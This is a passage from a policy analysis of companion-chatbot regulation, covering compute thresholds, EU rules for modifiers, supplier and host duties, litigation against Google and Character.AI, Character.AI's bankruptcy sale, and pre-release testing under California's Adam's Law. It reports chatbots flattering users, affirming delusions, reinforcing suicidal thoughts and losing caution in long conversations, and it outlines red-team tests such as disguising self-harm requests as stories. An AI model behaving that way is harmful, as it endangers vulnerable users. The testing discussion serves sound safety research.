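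A federal floor avoids this problem because states could still add duties about companionship. Jacobs described the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy said it would let Utah and other states set their own safeguards. Companies would still face different rules in different states, which was the original complaint. For companion chatbots, that seems worth accepting while the federal proposals contain so little about individual users.

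### What a compute threshold misses

Compute thresholds have lasted because they are easy to apply. A developer can calculate training compute before training starts, from the planned size of the model and its training data. A regulator can check the figure against the number of chips used and how long they ran. Neither has to interpret a phrase like "social needs". Compute is also a reasonable guide to dangers that grow with a model's abilities, since a model that can help design a weapon will usually be one of the most powerful.

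A model doesn't need to be very capable to serve as a companion. Google used about 3.6 × 10²³ operations to train LaMDA, the conversational model that Character.AI's founders worked on. That is about 1/28 of the EU's threshold and 1/280 of California's. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who had talked with LaMDA at length, publicly claimed that it was sentient. One engineer's reaction is weak evidence, but ordinary users were forming romantic attachments to Replika in the same period. Models have improved since then, so a developer today can produce a better companion than LaMDA with less compute.

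Lowering the threshold would help, but it would soon cover models that are very cheap to train. To include LaMDA, the threshold would have to be around 10²³ operations, which the Commission already uses as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. A model with 7 billion parameters reaches that level after training on 2.4 trillion tokens. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, this training takes about 69,000 chip-hours. At $2 an hour, it costs roughly $140,000, which is less than the $200,000 testing programme considered earlier.

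The experts who drafted the EU's chapter worry about the opposite. They assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, but they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years. They want the Commission to raise the threshold or find a better test so that it can concentrate on the most advanced models. Both worries are reasonable, because they concern dangers as different as bioweapons and loneliness, and a single threshold cannot work well for both.

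The threshold matters less when a companion app rents one of the leading models, because the laws already cover that model's developer. It also matters less for Product B, because a companion law can bind its operator directly. The clearest gap in coverage is for apps like Product A, which are built on smaller open-weight models.

### Reach and intended use as alternatives

A legislature could instead count a model's users across all the products built on it. If 200 apps of Product A's size ran on the same model, up to 80 million people a month would be talking to it, although no single app would look large. The EU's chapter already treats the number of end users, including those who reach the model through other companies' products, as a possible source of systemic risk.

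A threshold based on the number of users works best when the developer rents out its model, because the developer then has customers' accounts and usage records. The developer of an open-weight model sees only downloads, and one download might serve 400,000 people or nobody. The threshold also can't trigger testing before a model's first release, because the model has no users yet. To address this, a drafter could base the duty on the audience of the developer's previous model, or allow six months for testing after a new model passes the threshold. The count should include only people who hold conversations with the model, because otherwise the duty would also cover software that translates menus.

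Intended use is a more direct test. Developers often produce a base model, which continues whatever text it receives, and then train a chat version to take turns in conversation and follow instructions. A developer that releases a chat version expects people to talk to it, so a law could cover developers that release such a version for use in consumer chatbots.

Developers would find ways around a test based on their own descriptions of their models. They could add "not for companionship" to a licence without changing anything else, just as Product A could be renamed a productivity coach. The test should therefore be whether use in companion products is reasonably foreseeable. Some developers might make this test less effective by releasing only the base model and leaving others to add the chat training, but that would also make the model less convenient for app makers.

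Used alone, the test would cover a student who trains a tiny chatbot for a course. Adding a low compute threshold would exclude most such projects. For example, the law could cover developers that release a chat version of a model trained with more than 10²³ operations. The developer of Product A's model would be covered if it released a chat version, because the model was trained with 63 times that many operations. A student who fine-tuned an existing model on a few hundred examples would not be covered, as long as the law counted only the operations in the student's own training. This threshold would cover many more companies than SB 53 does, so the duties would have to cost much less to meet. One such duty would be to run a shared set of tests for flattery and crisis responses and publish the results.

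The law would also need a definition of harm that covers harm to a single person. If it used SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, the developer of Product A's model would have to assess the risk of bioweapons but not how the model responds to a suicidal teenager. The wording of the EU's incident rules is more suitable because it covers a single death and serious harm to a person's mental health.

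## Companies that modify, host or supply a model

Companion laws apply to Product A's operator, which did not train the model and may be unable to examine it. The model's developer could examine it, but these laws give the developer no duties to the app's users because it doesn't offer a chatbot.

Other companies help bring a model to its users. A website may distribute the model file, and a cloud company may rent out the chips that run the model. Operators that rent a model send each message to the developer's servers through an interface.

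### Which models companion apps run on

Operators seldom publish which model they use, and they can switch without telling anyone. The cases that have become public show several different arrangements.

The early tragedies that Fraser and colleagues list include the death of a Belgian father after a chatbot on the app Chai reinforced his suicidal thoughts. Vice reported in 2023 that Chai ran a fine-tuned version of GPT-J, an open-weight model that the volunteer research group EleutherAI had released for free two years earlier. EleutherAI trained the 6-billion-parameter model on about 400 billion tokens, which took about 1.4 × 10²² operations, or about 1/700 of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

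Replika's operator used OpenAI's GPT-3 for a time and later moved to smaller models that it ran itself. Character.AI began by training its own models, but announced at the time of its 2024 deal with Google that it would use other companies' models more. It was therefore shifting from developing models to modifying them, while its users continued to use the same app.

These examples show that a company's role can change quickly, so a law that assigns duties by role has to go by what the company is currently doing. The examples do not show how common each arrangement is.

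### The EU's one-third rule

Under guidelines that the European Commission (2025) issued in July, a company that significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk becomes the "provider" of a new model and takes on a model developer's duties. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm guide, describes this as the underlying test. As a rule of thumb, the change is significant if the further training uses more than a third of the original training compute.

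Product A's operator would become a provider if its fine-tuning took 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of 6.3 × 10²⁴. It used about 8.4 × 10²⁰ operations to train on 2 billion tokens, so it would have to do 2,500 times as much training, on 5 trillion tokens. If all 400,000 users exchanged 100 messages a day with the app, at 50 tokens per message, it would take almost seven years to produce that much text.

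When a modifier doesn't know how much compute the original developer used, LexBlog explains, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. The second figure is far lower than the one for Product A. Oddly, an operator that trained the same model on 100 billion tokens would therefore become a provider if the developer had kept its compute secret, but not if the developer had published it.

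As before, the table assumes that a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. The first row assumes 4,000 rewritten replies of 250 tokens each, roughly the scale of the experiment in which Ibrahim and colleagues made models warmer.

| Further training of Product A's model | Tokens | Operations | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass through a small set of warm replies | 1 million | 4.2 × 10¹⁷ | 60 cents |
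| The operator's actual fine-tuning | 2 billion | 8.4 × 10²⁰ | $1,200 |
| Threshold if the original compute is unknown | 79 billion | 3.3 × 10²² | $46,000 |
| One-third threshold | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | $2.9 million |

The rule applies only to companies that modify another developer's model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that further training by the original developer never legally creates a new model. The developer remains responsible for the model throughout.

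Crossing the threshold would also have a limited effect, because a modifier's duties as a provider cover only its modification. If Product A's operator crossed it, the two rounds of training would add up to about 8.4 × 10²⁴ operations, still below the 10²⁵ that triggers the duties to assess and test. The operator would mainly have to document its extra training and adopt a copyright policy, and neither duty would require it to check whether the chatbot makes lonely people lonelier.

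### Whether compute measures the change that matters

Ibrahim and colleagues made models less reliable by training them on only a few thousand warm replies. Training Product A's model on a set that size, in one pass, would use about one five-millionth of the compute needed to reach the threshold. An operator that instead writes an affectionate system prompt uses no training compute.

Compute is also a poor measure of how much other modifications change a model. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reviews research showing that a modifier can cheaply remove a model's safety training while keeping most of its abilities. This can even happen by accident, when the modifier fine-tunes the model on ordinary, harmless data. The paper also cites a study of techniques for improving finished models, most of which raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold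 increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. The one-third rule leaves out nearly all such changes.

The European Commission's guidelines call training compute an "imperfect proxy", as the law firm DAC Beachcroft points out, and its *General FAQ* describes modifiers that become providers as exceptional. A high threshold is practical because a regulator could not supervise everyone who had adapted a model. Williams and colleagues report that Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing models, hosts more than 900,000 of them, many apparently modified versions of others.

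A more accurate measure of the same thing would probably still miss Product A, because the operator changed how the model treats people, which the Commission's test does not cover. Fine-tuning the model to be affectionate doesn't make it more general and probably changes its abilities very little. One app with 400,000 users also doesn't look like a systemic risk.

The AI Act can also reach the operator through its rules on AI systems. A company that builds a general-purpose model into a product is likely to be the provider of the resulting system, with its own duties. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report by a Brussels research centre, explains that someone who modifies a system so that it becomes high-risk may become its new provider and take on the provider's duties. This trigger depends on what the system is for, not on how much it was trained. If legislators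 added companionship to the high-risk list, the trigger would cover a company that turned a general chatbot into a companion, even if the company had changed only the prompt.

### Three ways to deal with modifiers

Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI consider three approaches. A government could regulate modifiers directly. It could require the original developer to reduce the risks of modification, for example by restricting what customers may change. Or it could impose no new duties and instead clarify how existing liability law applies to modifiers or publish voluntary guidance.

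They expect rules on original developers to be necessary, and think rules on modifiers may be justified where modifiers can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. Ideally, a law would bind a modifier only if its changes create such a risk, or are likely to, and if binding the modifier as well as the developer would meaningfully reduce that risk. Legislators could turn this into specific criteria, such as an amount of compute, or a general criterion, such as whether the modifier has reason to believe its changes are dangerous. Specific criteria are easier to apply, while general ones stay useful for longer but leave companies unsure whether the law covers them.

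Their paper is mostly about dangers such as cyberattacks and bioterrorism. They acknowledge that verifiable cases of harm from modified models are surprisingly scarce, partly because it is hard to prove that the modification caused the harm.

Modifiers who build companion apps are easier to find than those who remove a model's safeguards to plan an attack, because the apps have to advertise for users while the attackers will hide. A legislature can therefore impose duties on modifiers through their products, using the definition of a companion chatbot to pick out a small group from hundreds of thousands. Product A's operator would owe its duties for the whole chatbot, including any changes its fine-tuning made to the model, and nobody would need to calculate how many operations the fine-tuning used.

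This leaves out anyone who modifies a model but doesn't offer a product. Suppose a hobbyist fine-tunes a model to act as a devoted girlfriend and posts the file online, and thirty small apps download it. The duties bind each app's operator but not the hobbyist who created the behaviour. Requiring the hobbyist to publish what the training data contained would involve little work and would help all thirty operators. Requiring a testing programme would probably lead hobbyists to stop publishing or to publish anonymously.

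Restricting modification works well only when the developer keeps the model on its own servers. The developer can then refuse a customer's training data if it is full of sexual or possessive messages, or test each fine-tuned version before the customer can use it.

### What a supplier must tell an operator

An operator cannot assess a model it knows nothing about. Williams and colleagues note more generally that those who modify a model often know only partly how it was made, and may damage its safeguards without noticing.

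The AI Act deals with part of this problem. The developer of a general-purpose model must give documentation to companies that intend to build it into their own systems. The documentation has to help them understand the model's capabilities and limitations and meet their own legal duties. At a minimum it covers:

- the tasks the model is meant to perform and the kinds of system it can go into
- the developer's acceptable use policy
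- the model's design, number of parameters and licence
- the inputs and outputs it handles, including their maximum length
- the type and origin of its training data.

Most of this is what an engineer needs to connect the model to an app. A company running a companion chatbot would also want to know, for example, how often the model agrees with a user's false beliefs, or after how many messages its responses to talk of suicide get worse. The general requirement to explain "limitations" could arguably cover these facts, at least when the developer already knows them, as OpenAI does about long conversations. But the minimum list doesn't include tests for them, and a developer that never ran any would have no results to share.

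The Act's exemption for free and open-source models covers this duty, so the developer of Product A's model could publish the file without any explanation. The exemption has a good aim, to protect people who share their work for free, but it leaves the operators with the least access to the developer with the weakest right to information. A narrow exception would add little work for developers. It could require those that release a chat version of a model to state whether they tested it for flattery and crisis responses, and to publish any results.

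Updates also need a rule, because if a supplier changes a rented model without notice, every earlier assessment of the app may be out of date. The supplier could have to give, say, 30 days' notice of changes to the model's conversational behaviour and keep the old version available during that period, with an exception for urgent safety fixes.

Operators should also share information with developers. Product A's operator may be the first to discover that the model responds badly to one way of hinting at self-harm. If the operator tells the developer, other apps that use the model may benefit. Few operators have a commercial reason to do this, since the report might help a competitor or be used in a lawsuit.

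### What usage terms achieve

Suppliers already set rules for their customers by contract. Their terms may forbid sexual content involving minors, require age checks or rule out some kinds of product. Suppliers can change these terms faster than legislators can change the law, and a supplier that runs the model on its own servers can enforce them by cutting off a customer's access. Losing access could threaten a small companion app more immediately than a fine.

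A supplier can enforce its rules only if it checks what its customers build. When OpenAI opened its GPT Store in January 2024, its rules banned custom chatbots "dedicated to fostering romantic companionship", but users added many virtual girlfriends within days. Checking every customer is a large job even for a rich company. Williams and colleagues report that the number of organisations using Microsoft's service for OpenAI models grew from about 1,000 to more than 18,000 during 2023. Spending one hour on each of 18,000 customers would take ten people about a year.

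The supplier also earns money from the customers it would have to cut off, and it can change its terms or overlook a breach whenever it likes. A user who is harmed is not a party to the contract, so usually cannot enforce it. If one supplier is strict, an operator can move to another, or download a model whose developer cannot see how anyone uses it.

A supplier's terms can protect it more than they protect the user. Williams and colleagues mention disclaimers of liability for modifications as a sign that developers worry about those modifications. A clause that forbids companion apps lets the supplier say it never agreed to that use, whether or not it ever checked how the model was being used.

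A legislature could make suppliers' terms more useful without writing them. It could require suppliers to publish a policy on companionship and minors and take reasonable steps to enforce it against customers they host. A supplier would then break the law if it kept selling to an app that it knew was violating the policy. The duty should also cover violations the supplier could reasonably have discovered, because otherwise suppliers could avoid it by not checking.

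### Hosts and distributors

Australia's rules cover more of the AI supply chain than the American companion laws do. Its online safety code for "designated internet services", which the eSafety Commissioner administers, places duties on companion chatbots and, under clause 11, on platforms that distribute models. A site where app makers download open-weight models can therefore have duties even if it trained none of them and runs no chatbot.

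It makes sense to place a duty on the distributor, because it is often the last company with any control over an open-weight model. The developer may be a university group in another country, and the app's operator may be anonymous. The distributor knows which account uploaded the file and how many people have downloaded it. It can also set conditions for uploading, attach warnings and remove a model.

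A distributor cannot see how a model is used after someone downloads it. Removing the model file that Product A uses would not affect the copy on the operator's servers. The distributor also could not realistically test everything it hosts, since even a $50 check on each of 900,000 models would cost $45 million. It could more reasonably require uploaders to describe a model's intended use, respond to complaints, and look closely at the few hundred conversational models that people download most.

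The Australian code also addresses some dangers better than others. Fraser and colleagues consider it strong on restricting harmful content and holding companies to account, but would add measures against harmful relationships between users and chatbots. A distributor can recognise a model advertised for producing illegal images, but an overly affectionate model is hard to distinguish from others without extended use.

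Once the Digital Duty of Care replaces the code, a site that distributes models will presumably count as an online service and owe the new duty, but the models' developers probably will not. The eSafety Commissioner could resolve this by including the substance of clause 11 in guidance under the new law.

A cloud company that only rents out chips is less able to help, because it usually doesn't know what its customers' software says to people and would have to read private conversations to find out. It would be workable to require the company to stop serving a customer after an official order, but requiring it to supervise every customer's chatbot would harm privacy much more than it would improve safety.

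### The claim against Google

A legislature could also let courts decide when companies that modify, host or supply a model are responsible for harm. A court does not need a definition of "modifier" or "supplier", because it can examine what each company did and decide whether that contributed to the harm. Megan Garcia's lawsuit over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer, was the best-known attempt to hold a company further up the supply chain responsible.

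One of her claims treated Google as the maker of a component part. Under the usual American rule, the supplier of a part is liable for harm from the finished product if the part itself was defective, or if the supplier took a substantial role in building it into the product and this made the product defective. A company that sells sound bolts is not liable when someone else uses them in a badly designed ladder, but it may be liable if its engineers helped design the ladder.

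In May 2025 the judge let the component claim proceed against Google, which Garcia said had contributed technology and computing power to the app. She also allowed a claim that Google had aided Character Technologies' wrongdoing, which would have required proof that Google knew about it. Google had earlier refused to release LaMDA on safety grounds, which might have helped Garcia prove that knowledge.

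Character Technologies asked to appeal the ruling immediately on the question of whether its users had a right to receive the chatbot's output, according to MLex's *Character Technologies seeks appeal on question of users' rights* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025) reported that families filed three more complaints against both companies in September 2025. A Texas mother who had sued earlier told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) that Google "knowingly aided" the app's development and now held rights to the technology.

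No jury considered the argument. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, reported in January that the companies had agreed in principle to settle several of the cases. The families avoided years of litigation, but other suppliers still do not know how much help they can give a customer before becoming responsible for its chatbot.

The facts were also unusual, because most suppliers have not employed an app's founders, supplied its chips and later licensed its model. The developer of Product A's model has never spoken to the operator, so it took no part in building the model into the app. A plaintiff would have to show that the model was defective before the operator changed it. The developer would reply that the operator's fine-tuning caused the problem, and that a general-purpose part is not defective just because it is unsuitable for some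 products. It might also argue that it never sold anything.

Liability therefore works much better against suppliers that were closely involved than against those that publish a model and have no further involvement. It also applies only after harm has occurred. A supplier that fears a lawsuit may test more carefully, but it may instead limit its contact with customers and record as little as possible about what those customers do.

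New Jersey's bill A5607 would instead write duties into a statute. It is based on a model bill from EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group. The model bill covers every chatbot and every user, so no one would have to decide whether Product B is a companion. But a bill that binds only the company offering the product would cover both invented operators and miss the developer of Product A's model, however broadly it defines a chatbot. Garcia's theory could reach a supplier that such a bill would miss, but only after someone had been hurt and only if the supplier had been involved enough. The two approaches can operate together, provided the statute says that complying with it does not protect a company from lawsuits.

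### Character.AI's bankruptcy

The same technology can pass through several companies, as Character.AI's already has. PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* calls the 2024 deal with Google a "reverse acquihire" and reports at least six similar deals since early 2024. The Google deal left a company of roughly 70 people responsible for millions of users, without the engineers who had designed the system.

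Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and said it would wind the platform down if it found no suitable buyer (*An Update on Character.ai*, 2026). *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company partly blamed enormous legal costs, but said its business would have been unsustainable even without them. The case is therefore weak evidence that lawsuits or safety rules drive companion companies out of business.

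American bankruptcy law allows a company to sell its assets "free and clear" of existing claims. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), a court notice published by a company in bankruptcy, proposed such a sale. Buyers pay more for assets that come without old lawsuits, which gives creditors more to share. But the sale also separates the technology from responsibility for harm it has already caused.

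The first offer for the platform made this separation clear. It came from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which was formed on 13 November, the day before Character Technologies selected it as the opening bidder. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, examined the signed $10 million contract. The contract required a court order finding that the buyer had no liability for users' conversations before the sale. The seller made promises about minors, age checks and its dealings with state attorneys general, but these expired when the sale closed, and the buyer made no commitments about safety after that.

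Forty-two attorneys general objected to Character.AI's asset sale. The accounts for sale included more than 21 million in the United States, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). Most of the states' argument was about privacy, but they also told the court that nobody could transfer the platform without the safeguards that companion chatbot laws require, according to Hong's *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (2026).

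The terms had improved by the end of the auction. On 2 December, the company said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs had won the platform, the brand and the AI models with a bid of more than $32 million. The sale would exclude accounts belonging to users under 18. Disney won its non-exclusive $20 million licence. The court was due to consider both deals on 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete them around the end of the month.

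*Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand* (Dent, 2026) describes the winning bidder as a mystery company. Character Technologies had asked the court to keep the name of the bidder's financial backer confidential. A regulator would want to know who the backer is, because a company with no history and an unnamed backer gives little assurance that it can pay for a safety programme or a future judgment.

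If the court approves the sales, the companion laws would apply roughly as follows:

| Company | What it holds | Duties under companion laws |
|---|---|---|
| Character Technologies | The proceeds and the old claims against it | None for new conversations once it stops operating the app |
| Smirks and Pangs | The platform, brand, models and adult accounts | An operator's duties from the day it takes over |
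| Disney | A licence to some of the technology | None unless it offers a companion chatbot |
| Google | A licence from the 2024 deal | None from the licence alone |

A company that takes over a companion app also takes on the duties to its current users, because the companion laws bind whoever makes the chatbot available. A sale order can protect a buyer from old claims, but the buyer must ordinarily still obey the law when it runs the business.

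People the chatbot harmed before the sale are in a worse position, because their claims stay with the bankrupt company and they have to share its remaining assets with other creditors. A legislature could require companion operators above a certain size to carry insurance, which would still cover claims after an operator failed.

Jones (2026) argues in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* that the court should pause the sale until it knows how Character.AI built its models, because they may derive from data the company had no right to collect. If Character.AI trained them on children's conversations, leaving the children's accounts out of the sale would not remove what the models had learned. Smirks and Pangs would become responsible for the behaviour of models it had not trained and whose makers had mostly left.

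Safety records are valuable for the same reason. The assets on offer included internal risk scores for users the company had flagged, according to Hong. The attorneys general have good reason to oppose selling such scores to an unknown buyer. But an operator that takes over without these records may not know which users are in danger, or which changes to the chatbot have already gone wrong. A drafter could require that test results, incident summaries and past risk assessments, with users' names removed, go to anyone who acquires or licenses a companion model. Information about identifiable users would go only to the company that takes over their accounts, which could use it only to protect them.

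## Assigning risk assessment and testing before release

One company can run all the tests for Product B before release. For Product A, the model's developer is well placed to run some tests before any app exists, but others need the finished app, which only the operator has.

### What a developer can test before any product exists

A developer can test for risks that come from the model itself. Testers check whether the model refuses to help with self-harm by asking for dangerous information directly, disguising the request as a story or school project, and asking again after a refusal.

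To test whether a model agrees with delusions, a tester might pose as a man who believes his neighbour is sending him coded messages through the television. A good reply takes his fear seriously without confirming the belief. The tester then offers new "evidence" over several messages, since a model that doesn't confirm the belief at first may do so later.

To check how a model responds to a crisis, testers write messages that range from a plain statement of suicidal intent to a joke about not being around next year. They record whether the model detects the danger and whether it suggests a suitable person or service to contact.

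To test for drift, a gradual loss of caution in long conversations, testers send the same message at the start of a conversation, after 20 messages and after 200, and compare the replies. A developer that tested only new conversations would miss this weakness, which OpenAI has acknowledged.

A developer can also imitate the changes that modifiers will make to its model. Going by the earlier figures, one round of training on a few thousand warm replies would cost about 60 cents for the model behind Product A. The model's developer could make a warm version, give it some typical companion personas and repeat every test. If the warm version agreed with delusions much more often, the developer could change the training or warn app makers before publishing the model. But Product A will use a different persona, which these tests would not cover.

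### What only the operator can test

Product A's operator wrote the persona, so only the operator can check how that character responds when a user says she has stopped eating. A character written to adore the user may praise her willpower, even if the underlying model would have expressed concern without the persona.

To test memory, the operator can load the app with three months of invented conversations, including one about a past suicide attempt, and then start a new conversation. Testers can see whether the chatbot uses the stored conversations to recognise a warning sign, or mentions the suicide attempt in order to keep the user talking.

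Notifications need their own test. Suppose a simulated user writes that she can't go on, then closes the app. If the next automatic message is a cheerful "Guess what I dreamed about you!", the operator has not connected its notifications to its crisis detector.

The operator also knows the most about its users, including their ages, their languages and when they use the product. It can ask some of them to try the safety features. A parental alert may work in internal tests and still fail because parents cannot find the setting that turns it on.

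Neither company can test in advance for dependence that takes months to develop. A simulated user can complete six months of conversation in an afternoon, but it does not become lonely or dependent as a person can. Tests can find behaviour that seems likely to encourage dependence, such as a chatbot pleading with a user who says goodbye, but detecting the dependence itself requires monitoring after release.

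### One test, step by step

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CompanionSafe*, tested how ten models behave when they play a companion. Their method shows what a developer or operator could do without putting real users at risk:

1. The researchers started from a published list of 13 kinds of harmful companion behaviour, including manipulation, control and content about self-harm. They used a language model to break these down into 135 specific behaviours, and checked each one themselves.
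2. They built simulated users from 23 attributes, such as age, mood, finances and social support. After removing contradictory combinations, such as a married schoolchild, they selected 100 users for each kind of harm, or 1,300 in all.
3. A language model wrote a companion character to suit each user. It also wrote a short scenario that gave the user a reason to turn to the companion and a line of conversation that might draw out the harmful behaviour.
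4. One model played the user, with instructions to press for that behaviour. The model under test played the companion and saw only the character description and the conversation, so it had no notice of what the researchers were looking for.
5. Each pair held four separate conversations, of one, three, five and seven turns. A turn is one message and one reply.
6. Another model acted as judge. It marked a conversation unsafe if the companion clearly showed the harmful behaviour, and identified the replies where this happened.

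The researchers measured the judge's agreement with human reviewers at 0.95, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Turns in the conversation | Average failure rate of ten models | GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | Qwen3-32B (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8% | 1.2% | 23.0% |
| 3 | 19.7% | 3.5% | 40.5% |
| 5 | 25.1% | 5.1% | 51.3% |
| 7 | 28.1% | 5.4% | 57.9% |

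Only 16 per cent of the seven-turn conversations that failed went wrong at the first reply, so a tester who read only first replies would have missed the rest.

About 4.6 per cent of all seven-turn conversations first went wrong at the opening reply, and about 2.2 per cent at each of the last two, so these figures are not evidence that the models grew less careful as they talked. Longer conversations may fail more often simply because they contain more replies. The later figures look better partly because the conversations more prone to failure had already failed by then.

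A good overall safety record was also a poor guide to how a model behaved in a relationship. GPT-5.6 Luna had the lowest overall failure rate but failed 27 per cent of the conversations about infidelity. Many people would consider infidelity by a fictional partner less serious than encouraging self-harm, so a company should not combine all 13 kinds of harm in one score. But the five safest models also failed more often on the four relationship harms as a group (9.5 per cent) than on the other nine harms (6.4 per cent).

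The simulated users were trying to cause failures, so these are not the failure rates that ordinary users would see. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that invented conversations may miss much of how real people talk, and that seven turns is short. A teenager who sends a message every 30 seconds would reach that limit in three and a half minutes. The test also gave each model a character description but none of the memory, notifications or filters of a real app.

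The researchers then used the failures to train a filter that reads each reply and labels the kind of harm, if any. It labelled 74 per cent of test examples correctly, compared with 47 per cent for the filter they started from. Because about one label in four was still wrong, Product A's operator could use such a filter as an extra safeguard but should not rely on it alone.

### How many conversations are enough

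Suppose a company runs 300 test conversations about suicidal thoughts and the chatbot handles all of them well. The true failure rate could still be above zero, because the company may have been lucky. If the chatbot fails in a proportion p of such conversations, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent. If the true rate were any higher, a clean run would happen less than one time in 20. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

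p ≈ 3/n

A test of 300 conversations with no failures supports a claim that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, and a test of 3,000 with no failures supports a claim that it is below 0.1 per cent.

The significance of these rates depends on how many people use the product. If users express suicidal thoughts at the rate OpenAI reported, about 600 Product A users do so each month and about 750,000 Product B users do so each week. The table assumes that each of these users has one conversation of the kind tested.

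| Test conversations without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows for Product A | Failures this allows for Product B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 6 a month | 7,500 a week |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.6 a month | 750 a week |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.06 a month | 75 a week |

If both products complete 3,000 test conversations without a bad one, Product A's operator can expect at most about seven bad conversations a year, and Product B's operator at most 39,000. To lower that limit to one a week, Product B's operator would need 2.25 million test conversations without a bad one. A law that set one sample size for every operator would therefore give much weaker protection, in absolute terms, to users of the largest products. A drafter could instead require 3,000 conversations from every operator and more from those with larger audiences.

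Simulated conversations are cheap enough to use for testing before release. If each cost 5 cents in computing fees, 3,000 would cost $150. Reading them all, at three minutes each, would take people 150 hours, so most companies would use an automated judge and have staff check a sample.

The formula depends on conditions that companies can easily break. The trials must be independent, which 3,000 conversations made by running 30 scripts 100 times each are not. If the chatbot always passes or always fails a given script, the company has learned about only 30 situations, and the bound is closer to 10 per cent. The conversations must also resemble those of real users. And if the judge misses a fifth of the failures, 3,000 trials with no detected failures support a bound of only about 0.125 per cent.

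A test that finds one failure is still useful. One failure in 3,000 conversations raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.1 to about 0.16 per cent. If the company fixes that failure, it needs to test the chatbot on new conversations. A clean result on the original ones proves little, because the company has adjusted the chatbot to pass them.

### What Adam's Law requires

California's Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires an operator that admits children to write a "comprehensive risk assessment" before it releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. The assessment must cover four kinds of harm from a child's use of the chatbot:

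- reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm
- severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm "to a reasonable child"
- highly offensive intrusions on legally protected privacy
- discrimination that breaks state or federal law.

The words "reasonable child" could weaken protection for the children in most danger, who are often unusually vulnerable. An operator might argue that the same conversations would not have badly affected a healthy child. That argument would not work for suicide or self-harm, because the clause on physical harm contains no such limit. Dependence is harder to classify, because a teenager who has given up her friends for a chatbot but is not ill may not have suffered "severe" harm.

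For each harm, the assessment must summarise the results of "any evaluation" and describe the methods in general terms. The operator must also name the public benchmarks and research it consulted, along with any experts who helped it develop new methods. If it used only public benchmarks, such as CompanionSafe, it must explain why it ran no other tests. This rule is useful because developers may have trained their models to do well on public tests, and because no public test includes the operator's own persona.

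The law sets no sample size and no pass mark. An operator could run ten conversations, see no failures and report that result, even though it is compatible with a failure rate of 26 per cent. The operator must then take measures that "reasonably mitigate" the risks it found, which gives it some reason to test less thoroughly. A regulator could address both problems by publishing a minimum number of test conversations for each harm.

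The law also lists 14 kinds of behaviour that operators must take reasonable measures to prevent, which testers can use as a test plan. The list includes expressing romantic interest in a child, flattering a child excessively, encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, and discouraging breaks. Testing each behaviour with 3,000 conversations would take 42,000 conversations in total, which would cost $2,100 at 5 cents per conversation.

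Some default settings reduce what the operator has to test. Until a parent changes them, the app must limit children to one hour per session and two hours a day, and must switch off notifications and long-term memory. An operator can offer memory by default to users aged 16 and over only if it has effective controls against the gradual weakening of its safety measures. The law lists limits on long conversations as one such control, so legislators evidently knew about this problem. Unlike New York's S9051B, the law also lets the chatbot remember whatever it needs to keep a child safe.

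#### Publication, audits and dates

Operators must publish a child safety policy, but they do not have to publish the risk assessment or send it to the state. The policy describes in general terms how they prevent the four harms and meet the law's other requirements. Parents can learn from the policy that a company has a crisis protocol, but not how often the protocol failed in testing.

An operator must give its independent auditor all the documents the auditor reasonably needs. The operator then sends the attorney general a summary of the auditor's report within 30 business days and posts a shorter one online within 90 days. The attorney general can obtain the full report "for cause".

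Most of the duties begin six months after the law takes effect, as Eichen and Leong explain, and the audits come much later.

| Date | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2027 | Risk assessments, child safety policies and crisis protocols |
| 1 January 2028 | A first test of the safety controls with children and parents, repeated every two years |
| 1 January 2029 | First audits of operators with annual revenue of at least $500 million, repeated every two years |
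| 1 January 2032 | Audits of smaller operators |

Product B's operator will very probably need an audit by 2029. Product A's operator can wait until 2032, so for four and a half years no one outside the company has to check its assessments. Small operators reasonably object to the cost of audits, but the state could have required them to file their assessments at almost no cost.

The law contains two versions of the audit rules. Which one applies depends on AB 1405, a separate bill that creates a state registry of AI auditors. Governor Newsom has signed AB 1405, according to a news report by Ramos. If it takes effect by 1 January 2027, as seems likely, the shorter version will apply. That version omits the detailed rules on auditors' independence and the requirement that the lead auditor certify the results under penalty of perjury, presumably because the registry has its own standards.

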